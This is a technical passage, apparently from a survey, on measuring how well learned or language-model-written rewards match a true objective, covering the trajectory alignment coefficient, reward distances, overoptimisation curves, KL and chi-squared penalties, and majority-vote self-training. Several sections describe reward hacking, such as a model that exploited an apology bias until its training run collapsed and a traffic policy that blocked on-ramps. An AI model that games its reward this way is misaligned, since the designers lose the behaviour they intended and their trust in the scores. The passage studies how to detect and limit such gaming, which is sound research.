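A dozen trajectories gave a usable estimate here, but the task was simple and the researchers deliberately mixed poor, middling and good attempts. The variety of trajectories matters as much as their number. If no trajectory in the sample shows a robot pulling a door open by its edge, we can't tell from the coefficient that the reward encourages this. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting attempts from agents trained briefly on different rewards.

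In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues set a harder test by asking whether the coefficient could predict, before training, which of two rewards would produce the agent their model judge preferred. It needed about 100 of the judge's preferences to do comfortably better than chance. Each run had collected only 10 per round, too few for the coefficient-based filter described earlier. Even 100 may be optimistic, because the researchers drew those preferences from the same 400 they used to measure accuracy.

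Sampling error explains part of this. Suppose a reward orders 75% of pairs correctly, so its true coefficient is 0.5. With 10 independent pairs, the standard error of the measured coefficient is about 0.27, so the reward is hard to distinguish from one barely better than chance. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.09.

### The coefficient as a design aid

Two user studies tested whether the coefficient helps people choose or write rewards. In the 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used. Participants who saw only the rewards picked the one that trains better policies 65% of the time. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% of the time when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

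The choices were easier than this suggests. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained with the worse reward avoided hunger for fewer than 2 of 200 steps on average, while those trained with the better reward avoided it for roughly 30 to 50. The best possible policy reaches about 96. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people reject a nearly useless reward, but provides little evidence about choosing between two good ones. The ranking also came from the task's own score, so it was free of the errors a human expert would make.

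In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set the weights themselves, adjusting eight of them in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of landings, along with an expert's preference for each pair. Six also saw the coefficient, which only summarised this information. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

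The groups were tiny. The group without the coefficient had five people, with a reported mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Those figures are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap between the groups would have roughly halved. Participants with the coefficient also found the work less demanding, but they still tried 44 sets of weights on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

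### The coefficient as a training loss

Because tuning by hand takes so long, the 2026 study also trains rewards to maximise the coefficient directly. Counting pairs gives a learning algorithm no gradient to follow, so Muslimani and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function and call the result Soft-TAC:

$$\tilde{\sigma} = \mathbb{E}\left[y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\right]$$

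$G$ is the learned return, and $y$ is 1 if the oracle ranks $\tau_1$ higher and −1 if it ranks $\tau_2$ higher. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so for large $\alpha$ each pair counts only as right or wrong, and the formula gives the original coefficient.

The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is the cross-entropy loss, which fits the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. If the learned reward puts the wrong trajectory ahead by 3, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of 0.95, while Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$ has a gradient of only 0.01. Soft-TAC therefore barely corrects such pairs. This is useful when the label is wrong, but it also means that a correct label does little to fix a badly wrong reward.

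Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large $\alpha$, labelling errors do not change which reward is best if every pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. The proof does not cover the most worrying case for a language model, in which it usually mislabels one kind of pair, such as an arm that holds the handle compared with one that pulls it.

In three standard simulations, Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy was small or uncertain. A simulated spacecraft landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but this difference could easily be due to chance. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy. Training on the true reward gave 2,540, so both learned rewards left out much of what the true reward measures.

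The clearest gain came in Gran Turismo, where a single weight, for progress along the track, was learned from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. Soft-TAC set this weight to 7.0 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5, compared with a default of 1.0. Pairs that the reward could not fit produced a gradient that kept the cross-entropy weight low. The average best lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default.

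The same method can learn a driving style. When the comparisons ranked aggressive driving higher, Soft-TAC agents left the track more often than agents trained with either of the other rewards. This matched the stated preference, but the agents did not finish in significantly better positions.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of pairwise comparisons. Ratings let a person record that two attempts are both bad, which a comparison cannot express. But the training loss uses only the order of the ratings, so the learned reward still doesn't indicate where "good" begins.

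Once a reward has been trained to increase the coefficient, a high coefficient on the training pairs is no longer evidence that the reward agrees with the oracle. Testing agreement requires pairs that were not used in training.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Rank agreement covers only the collected trajectories, whereas a reward distance compares the two functions directly, usually over a broad sample of transitions. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work as a distance because the result depends on the rewards' scale. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values without changing any decisions, while a tiny reward and its negative have similar values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

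Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, a distance that is zero whenever two rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning two different functions can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this property as ideal for recognising equivalent rewards that have different values.

EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward to a standard form. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random next state, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The standard form is

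$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\big(m(s') - \bar{m}\big)$$

If shaping raises the potential of $s$, then $R(s,a,s')$ falls, but so does $m(s)$, which the formula subtracts, and the two changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

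Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. The original and shaped drawer rewards have a distance of 0, even though their raw values had a correlation of −1 over the successful attempt.

EPIC's weakness is that it samples the next state independently of the current one, so it can evaluate the reward for a transition in which a drawer is shut at one step and wide open at the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that uses the environment's dynamics to sample next states.

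Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, account for another harmless difference. When an action can lead to several next states by chance, only the average reward over those states affects how good a policy is. In a given environment, two rewards order all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and changes that preserve this average. STARC distances ignore all three. One way to compute them starts from

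$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is the next state, which can vary by chance, $\pi$ is any fixed policy and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is its expected return from state $s$. The result is how much better it is to take action $a$ now, and follow $\pi$ afterwards, than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The method then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

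We can check this on the drawer with a policy $\pi$ that holds the handle forever. Under the original reward, pulling is worth 1 and holding is worth 0, a difference of 1. Under the shaped reward, pulling is worth −9 and holding is worth −10, so the difference is still 1.

STARC needs the environment's dynamics and its distance applies only to that environment, so it suits a reward that will be used in one simulator. Skalse and colleagues show that the distance gives an upper bound on the loss of oracle reward there. EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, which helps if the reward will be used in a different simulator with the same states and actions.

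Both distances require an oracle that gives a reward for every transition, so they work with a test of the drawer's position but not with a person's ranking of races. If the oracle gives these rewards but is slow or expensive to query, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to it once. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the oracle, a learned reward within 0.2 of the stand-in is within 0.3 of the oracle.

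For cases with no oracle, they also suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different techniques, since a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. This is risky when one language model wrote all the rewards. For example, the Gran Turismo rewards would form a tight cluster once their weights were tuned, but only because the model kept repeating the same terms.

### The oracle score of a trained policy

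Training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it with F measures how good the policy is, which is what the designer cares about. But the score depends on the quality of both the reward and the training, so a bad score may mean only that the learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward.

A policy can also score well when the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states, which the user ranks A, B, C from best to worst. A learned reward that ranks them A, C, B still leads the agent to A, so the policy gets the highest possible score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state. The rank agreement over these states is only 0.33, so measuring it would have revealed the problem before A became unreachable.

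How well a reward agrees with F is separate from how easy the reward is to learn from. The cabinet's success test is F, so it agrees perfectly, but an untrained arm learns almost nothing from it. The pick-and-place reward with movement penalties is a similar case.

Measuring both the policy's score and the reward's rank agreement helps decide what to repair. If the policy scores badly but the reward ranks a varied set of attempts correctly, the likely problem is the training signal. Longer training may help, as may potential-based shaping, which can reward partial progress without changing which policy is best. If the reward also ranks the attempts wrongly, more training will probably make the policy worse, and the reward's terms or weights need to change first. If the policy scores well but the reward has poor rank agreement, the policy may be usable in the environment where it trained,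 but the reward needs a new test before anyone uses it in a different one.

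## Testing whether agreement survives optimisation

When two rewards agree on recorded trajectories, this shows only that they agree on the kinds of behaviour in those trajectories. Training then moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the learned reward scores highest. That behaviour may be rare in the recorded trajectories, in which case the two rewards have hardly been compared on it.

Suppose just under half of a robot's recorded attempts are failures, which both rewards score 0, and just under half are successes, which both score 1. In the remaining one in a thousand, the robot does something odd, which the learned reward scores 2 and the oracle scores 0. The average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, and the correlation between the rewards is 0.99. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward always does the odd thing. It earns an oracle reward of 0 instead of a possible 1, so its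 regret (the oracle reward lost by following the learned reward) is 1, the worst possible here. Someone who checked 100 recorded attempts would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the odd behaviour.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model in training learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until the training run collapsed.

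### From a small error to a large loss

The loss can set in after a period of real improvement. Training for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them than the old one did. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is the starting policy with its probabilities reweighted:

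$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

The learned reward $R$ appears in an exponent, so errors on high-scoring behaviour matter far more than errors elsewhere. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this point to argue against judging reward models by their average prediction error. Applying the formula to the robot gives the following results.

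| Optimisation strength, 1/β | KL divergence from the starting policy | Learned reward | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 2.77 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 5.60 | 1.86 | 0.14 |

At first the policy mostly replaces failures with successes, so both rewards rise. The oracle reward peaks when the odd behaviour makes up about 4% of attempts. The learned reward keeps rising past this peak, so it doesn't show that the oracle reward has started to fall.

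Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far the two rewards can drift apart. If $L$ is the mean squared error on the data used to train the reward, then under the new policy the average rewards differ by at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\sqrt{L}$$

The first factor, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the data. The quantity $1+\chi^2$ is the average, over the old data, of the squared ratio of each behaviour's new probability to its old one. For the policy that always does the odd thing, the ratio is 1,000 for one attempt in a thousand and 0 for the rest, so $1+\chi^2 = 1{,}000$ and the first factor is 31.6. Multiplying this by the root-mean-square error of 0.063 gives 2, exactly the gap between the learned reward of 2 and the oracle reward of 0.

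The example is a worst case. A policy can move as far from the data without any loss if the learned reward is right about the new behaviour. The bound also requires everything the new policy does to appear in the data, even if only rarely. If the odd behaviour had never occurred in the data, $L$ would be zero and the bound would not apply.

### Which rewards can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is completely safe to optimise a substitute for the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

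$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 per clean room, but the substitute counts only the attic and the bedroom. No pair of policies meets the definition if each policy either always cleans a given room or never does, but some pairs do if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 under both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, scores 0.9 under the substitute and 1.9 under the true reward.

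Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, once policies can choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This remains true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite list of policies, an unhackable substitute that differs from the true reward always exists, but the proof constructs it from the true reward.

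Almost any reward that a language model writes, even a good one, will therefore be hackable. The theorem concerns whether a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never make that change. For example, if the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, its true score is 1.5. Maximising the substitute makes it clean the attic and the bedroom every time, which raises the true score to at least 2. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five.

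### Why the oracle reward rises before it falls

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why this often happens in training. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by its reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible frequencies fill a region with flat sides. Training moves the policy roughly in the learned reward's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side.

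A two-dimensional version shows the effect. Let $x$ be how far a robot opens a drawer, up to 1, and $y$ be how hard it yanks, up to 3. The learned reward is $x + y$, and the oracle reward is $x - 0.5y$. Training raises $x$ and $y$ equally from zero until the drawer is fully open, when the learned reward is 2 and the oracle reward is 0.5. After that, only harder yanking can raise the learned reward. When $y$ reaches 3, the learned reward has risen to 4 and the oracle reward has fallen to −0.5.

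To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and random ones, along with pairs of random rewards that differed by varying amounts. The true reward dropped after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. Drops were less likely when the angle between the two reward directions (one of the STARC distances introduced earlier) was small. The 19.3% rate depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for rewards written by language models, whose mistakes are unlikely to be random.

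They also derive a stopping rule, for which the user supplies the largest plausible angle $\theta$ between the learned reward and the oracle. Training stops once the gain in learned reward per unit of distance travelled falls below $\sin\theta$ times the learned reward's size. In the drawer example, $\theta$ is 72 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The gain is 1.41 until the drawer is open and 1 afterwards, so training stops at the best point.

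The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule has to protect against every oracle within the angle $\theta$, and most of those rewards would have risen with more training. If the drawer's oracle had been $x + 0.5y$, the same threshold would have stopped training at a reward of 1.5 out of a possible 2.5. Setting $\theta$ too low voids the guarantee, and estimating $\theta$ properly requires some access to the oracle.

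### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the kind of evidence that a designer usually has, which is that the learned reward works on familiar behaviour. They assume that the learned reward $\tilde{R}$ has a correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions of a reference policy $\pi_0$. Hacking then means ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns. Let $g$ be a new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, and $\tilde{g}$ its gain in learned reward. Both are averages per step, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy ($\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ for the learned reward). Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

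$$g \ge \frac{\tilde{g} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the reference policy's.

In the three-kinds example, $r$ is 0.992. For the policy that always succeeds, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.87 standard deviations, and the true gain is 1.00. For the policy that always does the odd thing, the theorem allows a loss of 1.00, and the true loss is almost exactly that. Training can therefore maximise the learned reward minus $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This penalised score is 0.94 for the successful policy and close to zero for the odd one. The best policy under this score still does the odd thing in about 2% of attempts, which gives an oracle reward of 0.98. The highest oracle reward that any KL penalty can achieve in this example is 0.92, as shown in the table above. KL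 divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it penalises rare behaviour much less than $\chi^2$ does.

The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Penalties for language models usually compare action probabilities. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the policy visits detects this. The table gives the median true reward in three simulations (higher is better).

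| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The traffic policy trained without a penalty raised average speed, as intended, but did so by blocking the motorway on-ramps. Both penalties prevented failures like this, but on the pandemic task even the better one recovered only a small part of the possible gain. The table also makes the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each. Someone who couldn't do this would have to guess the strength, or estimate $r$ from a sample of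 oracle scores.

The theorem limits the damage but doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it no longer applies if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does. It also excludes some harmless rewards, because shaping can make the step-by-step correlation negative.

### Overoptimisation curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard account of this failure in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell while the learned models' score kept rising.

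In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues' language model scored 16.81 with a KL penalty, 9.16 without one, and 16.37 before training. Both results can hold, because a penalty keeps a long run from diverging too far, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence may work about as well.

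Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far to go for a given amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy trained on $M$ comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most $K$, can improve on the starting policy by at most

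$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this ceiling and only increases the risk of exploiting errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by just 38%.

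The square-root-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, with random noise added in some runs. Neither the theory nor the experiments cover a labeller that consistently prefers one kind of bad answer, so the formula is probably optimistic for a language model's own rankings.

### What another round of revision can fix

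Refinement has an advantage over training once on a fixed reward, because each new policy shows what the current reward encourages. After one round in the three-kinds example, every new trajectory contains the odd behaviour. A reviser that identifies this behaviour as a failure can correct the score immediately. But if the reviser, like the reward, gives the behaviour a 2, the new data will fit the reward perfectly, as with the GPT-4 rankings of opened drawers that would have lowered the weight on pulling.

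The number of rounds also limits how many flaws the search can fix. If a reward has ten separate flaws, a policy that fully exploits the flaw that yields the most reward reveals only that flaw. The next appears after the reviser has fixed the first, so a search with five rounds would end with at least five flaws left.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how repeating RLHF affects overoptimisation when the labels are reliable. They trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, a larger gold model compared fresh responses to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model learned from the comparisons, and the language model trained on the new reward. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence, though some overoptimisation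 remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did clearly better than those trained only on the latest batch, probably because the older data still covered behaviour that the policy had abandoned. Restarting the language model from its original state in each round was also clearly safer than continuing from the previous round's model. With continued training, a model that had overoptimised in the second round did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Self-alignment is more exposed to this problem than *Eureka* because it keeps training the same policy, whereas *Eureka* trains a fresh one on every reward.

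*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) aims comparisons at likely faults in the reward. Its method collects preferences between trajectories from the newly trained policy and trajectories from a reference policy. When a preference contradicts the reward, a neural network learns a correction, preferably one that lowers the worse trajectory's score and leaves the better one's unchanged. On tasks known to cause reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

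*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on the old data, without new labels, and gives more weight to responses that the current policy would produce. This improved the final policies, but it can't correct errors on behaviour missing from the old data. In the robot example, the correction would depend on about one labelled attempt in every thousand.

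In the studies by Wolf et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al., the labels came from the gold or true reward, so the results show how well revision works when the reviser can recognise errors. A language model revising its own reward may do considerably worse, depending on which errors it shares with the reward.

### Retraining on the finished reward

A policy that learned while the reward was changing, as in self-alignment, isn't a clean test of the final reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore freeze the finished reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and score that agent with the true reward.

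One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with rewards learned from comparisons. Giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons made it run better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward ran worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good attempts, so the reward model saw few examples of the clumsy behaviour new agents start with. In a simple two-room grid, averaging five reward models instead of using one made almost no difference to the original agents, but it removed the failures among the new agents, some of which had earned almost no reward. Scoring only the original agent, as is usual, would have missed both effects.

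A reward can also suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this on the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues introduced. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how long agents trained on them avoided hunger, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Across four learning algorithms and 107 rewards written by people, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C, and a large gap remained when the researchers repeated the comparison 30 times.

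These scores sum performance over all of training, so a reward that leads to slow learning scores low even if the final policy is good. The evidence also comes from one small task. Still, correlations this close to zero mean that the best reward under one set-up is a poor predictor of the best under another. A refinement loop that tests every candidate with the same algorithm and settings therefore risks choosing a reward that would not be the best under others.

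Human experts had the same problem. Of 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That 68% is probably somewhat inflated, because each person's final choice was compared with every earlier attempt under all three algorithms. More worrying, 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed to do the task properly in the hardest layouts.

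These results suggest a test for any reward that someone intends to reuse:

1. Freeze the reward, including any weights that the loop adjusted during training.
2. Train new policies from scratch with several new random seeds. The drop in LEARN-Opt's scores on new seeds shows why the search's own seed is not enough.
3. Repeat the training with at least one other learning algorithm, after giving it reasonable settings of its own.
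4. Continue some runs well past the length used in the search. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their repaired rewards held up with new seeds, but that one failed under much longer training.
5. At regular intervals, record the learned return, the oracle score and the distance from the starting policy, and plot both rewards against the distance.

For a language model, the distance can be the KL divergence, which can be estimated from the model's own probabilities. For a robot, Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The more accurate the classifier is, the further the policy has moved.

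If the learned return rises while the oracle score falls, the reward is inaccurate for the behaviour the policy has found. The attempts with the highest learned return are the most likely to show the fault, so they are the first to watch. If both stay low, the algorithm has failed to optimise the reward. Booth and colleagues' A2C result can't be classified this way from the task score alone, so the plot should also include the learned return.

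A few runs without an exploit are weak evidence that a reward is safe. If training finds a serious exploit in one run out of five, there is about a one-in-three chance that five runs will all miss it. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

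## Replacing the answer key with a language model's own votes and judgements

When a language model trains on its own votes or judgements, the reward changes with every update, which makes retraining on a frozen reward harder to use as a test. Majority voting suits questions with a short final answer, while self-judging also works for open-ended responses. With both methods, the share of wrong labels seems to matter less than whether those labels push the model in the same direction.

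### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trains language models on maths questions without an answer key. For each question, the system samples 64 responses and uses the most common answer as the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves.

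The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each response with the others to the same question. If response $j$ to question $i$ has reward $r_{ij}$, its group-relative advantage is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i}{s_i}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the group's average reward and $s_i$ is either the standard deviation of the group's rewards or simply 1. One update combines all the questions in a batch:

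$$G = \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Moving the model's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient on the right makes response $y_{ij}$ to question $x_i$ more likely. The update therefore makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in a group has the same answer, all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on the update.

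Suppose a model gives 20 responses to a question whose correct answer is 15. Four responses give 12, three give 15, and the other 13 give various wrong answers. With $s_i = 1$, the advantages are as follows.

| Answer | Responses | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong, most common) | 4 | +0.80 | −0.15 |
| 15 (correct) | 3 | −0.20 | +0.85 |
| Other wrong answers | 13 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

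Majority voting encourages the popular wrong answer and discourages the correct one. Yet 13 of the 20 rewards are right, because a wrong answer that differs from the wrong label still gets 0, as it should. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

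The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because only about 13% of the model's responses to these problems were correct. A reward of 0 for every response would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

Training still raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, single responses were right more often on average than the original model's majority vote, which would have been impossible if the model had only learned to repeat its original votes.

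Some of that gain may not come from the votes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may also have seen the benchmark before. It could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. TTRL raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, which is better evidence for voting because random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse.

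### The case that voting only sharpens

The usual explanation considers one question at a time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from the share $p$ of responses that give the majority answer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the current policy, the reweighting formula introduced earlier gives the best policy a share of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

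With $\beta = 1$, three such updates would raise the majority answer's share from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Real updates achieve only part of this increase, but He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 1, provided the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. They call this process sharpening, because it strengthens preferences that the model already has. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure in which a popular wrong answer likewise gains votes from round to round.

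Taking more samples can't correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by a small sample from errors that would remain with unlimited samples.

| Chance that one response is correct | Wrong label from 5 samples | Wrong label from 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
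| 60% | 32% | 15% |
| 40% | 68% | 85% |

With more samples, the label more reliably matches the model's most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is right. Without outside information, there is no way to tell whether a strong majority is correct.

He and colleagues tested sharpening by training a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. They rewarded the model for confidence in its own output instead of using votes, but their theory covers both. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one.

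In two of their other experiments, training on some problems improved answers to others. They trained the model on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The same two had improved when the model trained on them directly, so their answers may have been easy to change. In another test, they trained the model with majority voting on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, and accuracy on two separate competition sets still improved. He and colleagues suggest that sharpening generalises to problems on which the model's confidence is justified. That may be right, but the formula above can't describe this effect because it covers only one question.

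### The case that wrong labels cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a wrong label does harm mainly when its error combines with errors from other questions in the batch. Training adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question.

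In the first batch of one training run, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update still increased the expected gold reward on 82% of them. The improvement came almost entirely from the gradients of other questions.

To analyse this, they compare the majority-vote update $G_{\text{mv}}$ with the gold update $G_{\text{gold}}$, which the answer key would have produced from the same responses:

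$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1 - b)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $b$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that voting fails to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update, and its relative length $R = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$ is the misdirection. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

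$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-b}{\sqrt{(1-b)^2 + R^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way. The misdirection depends on how the errors add up:

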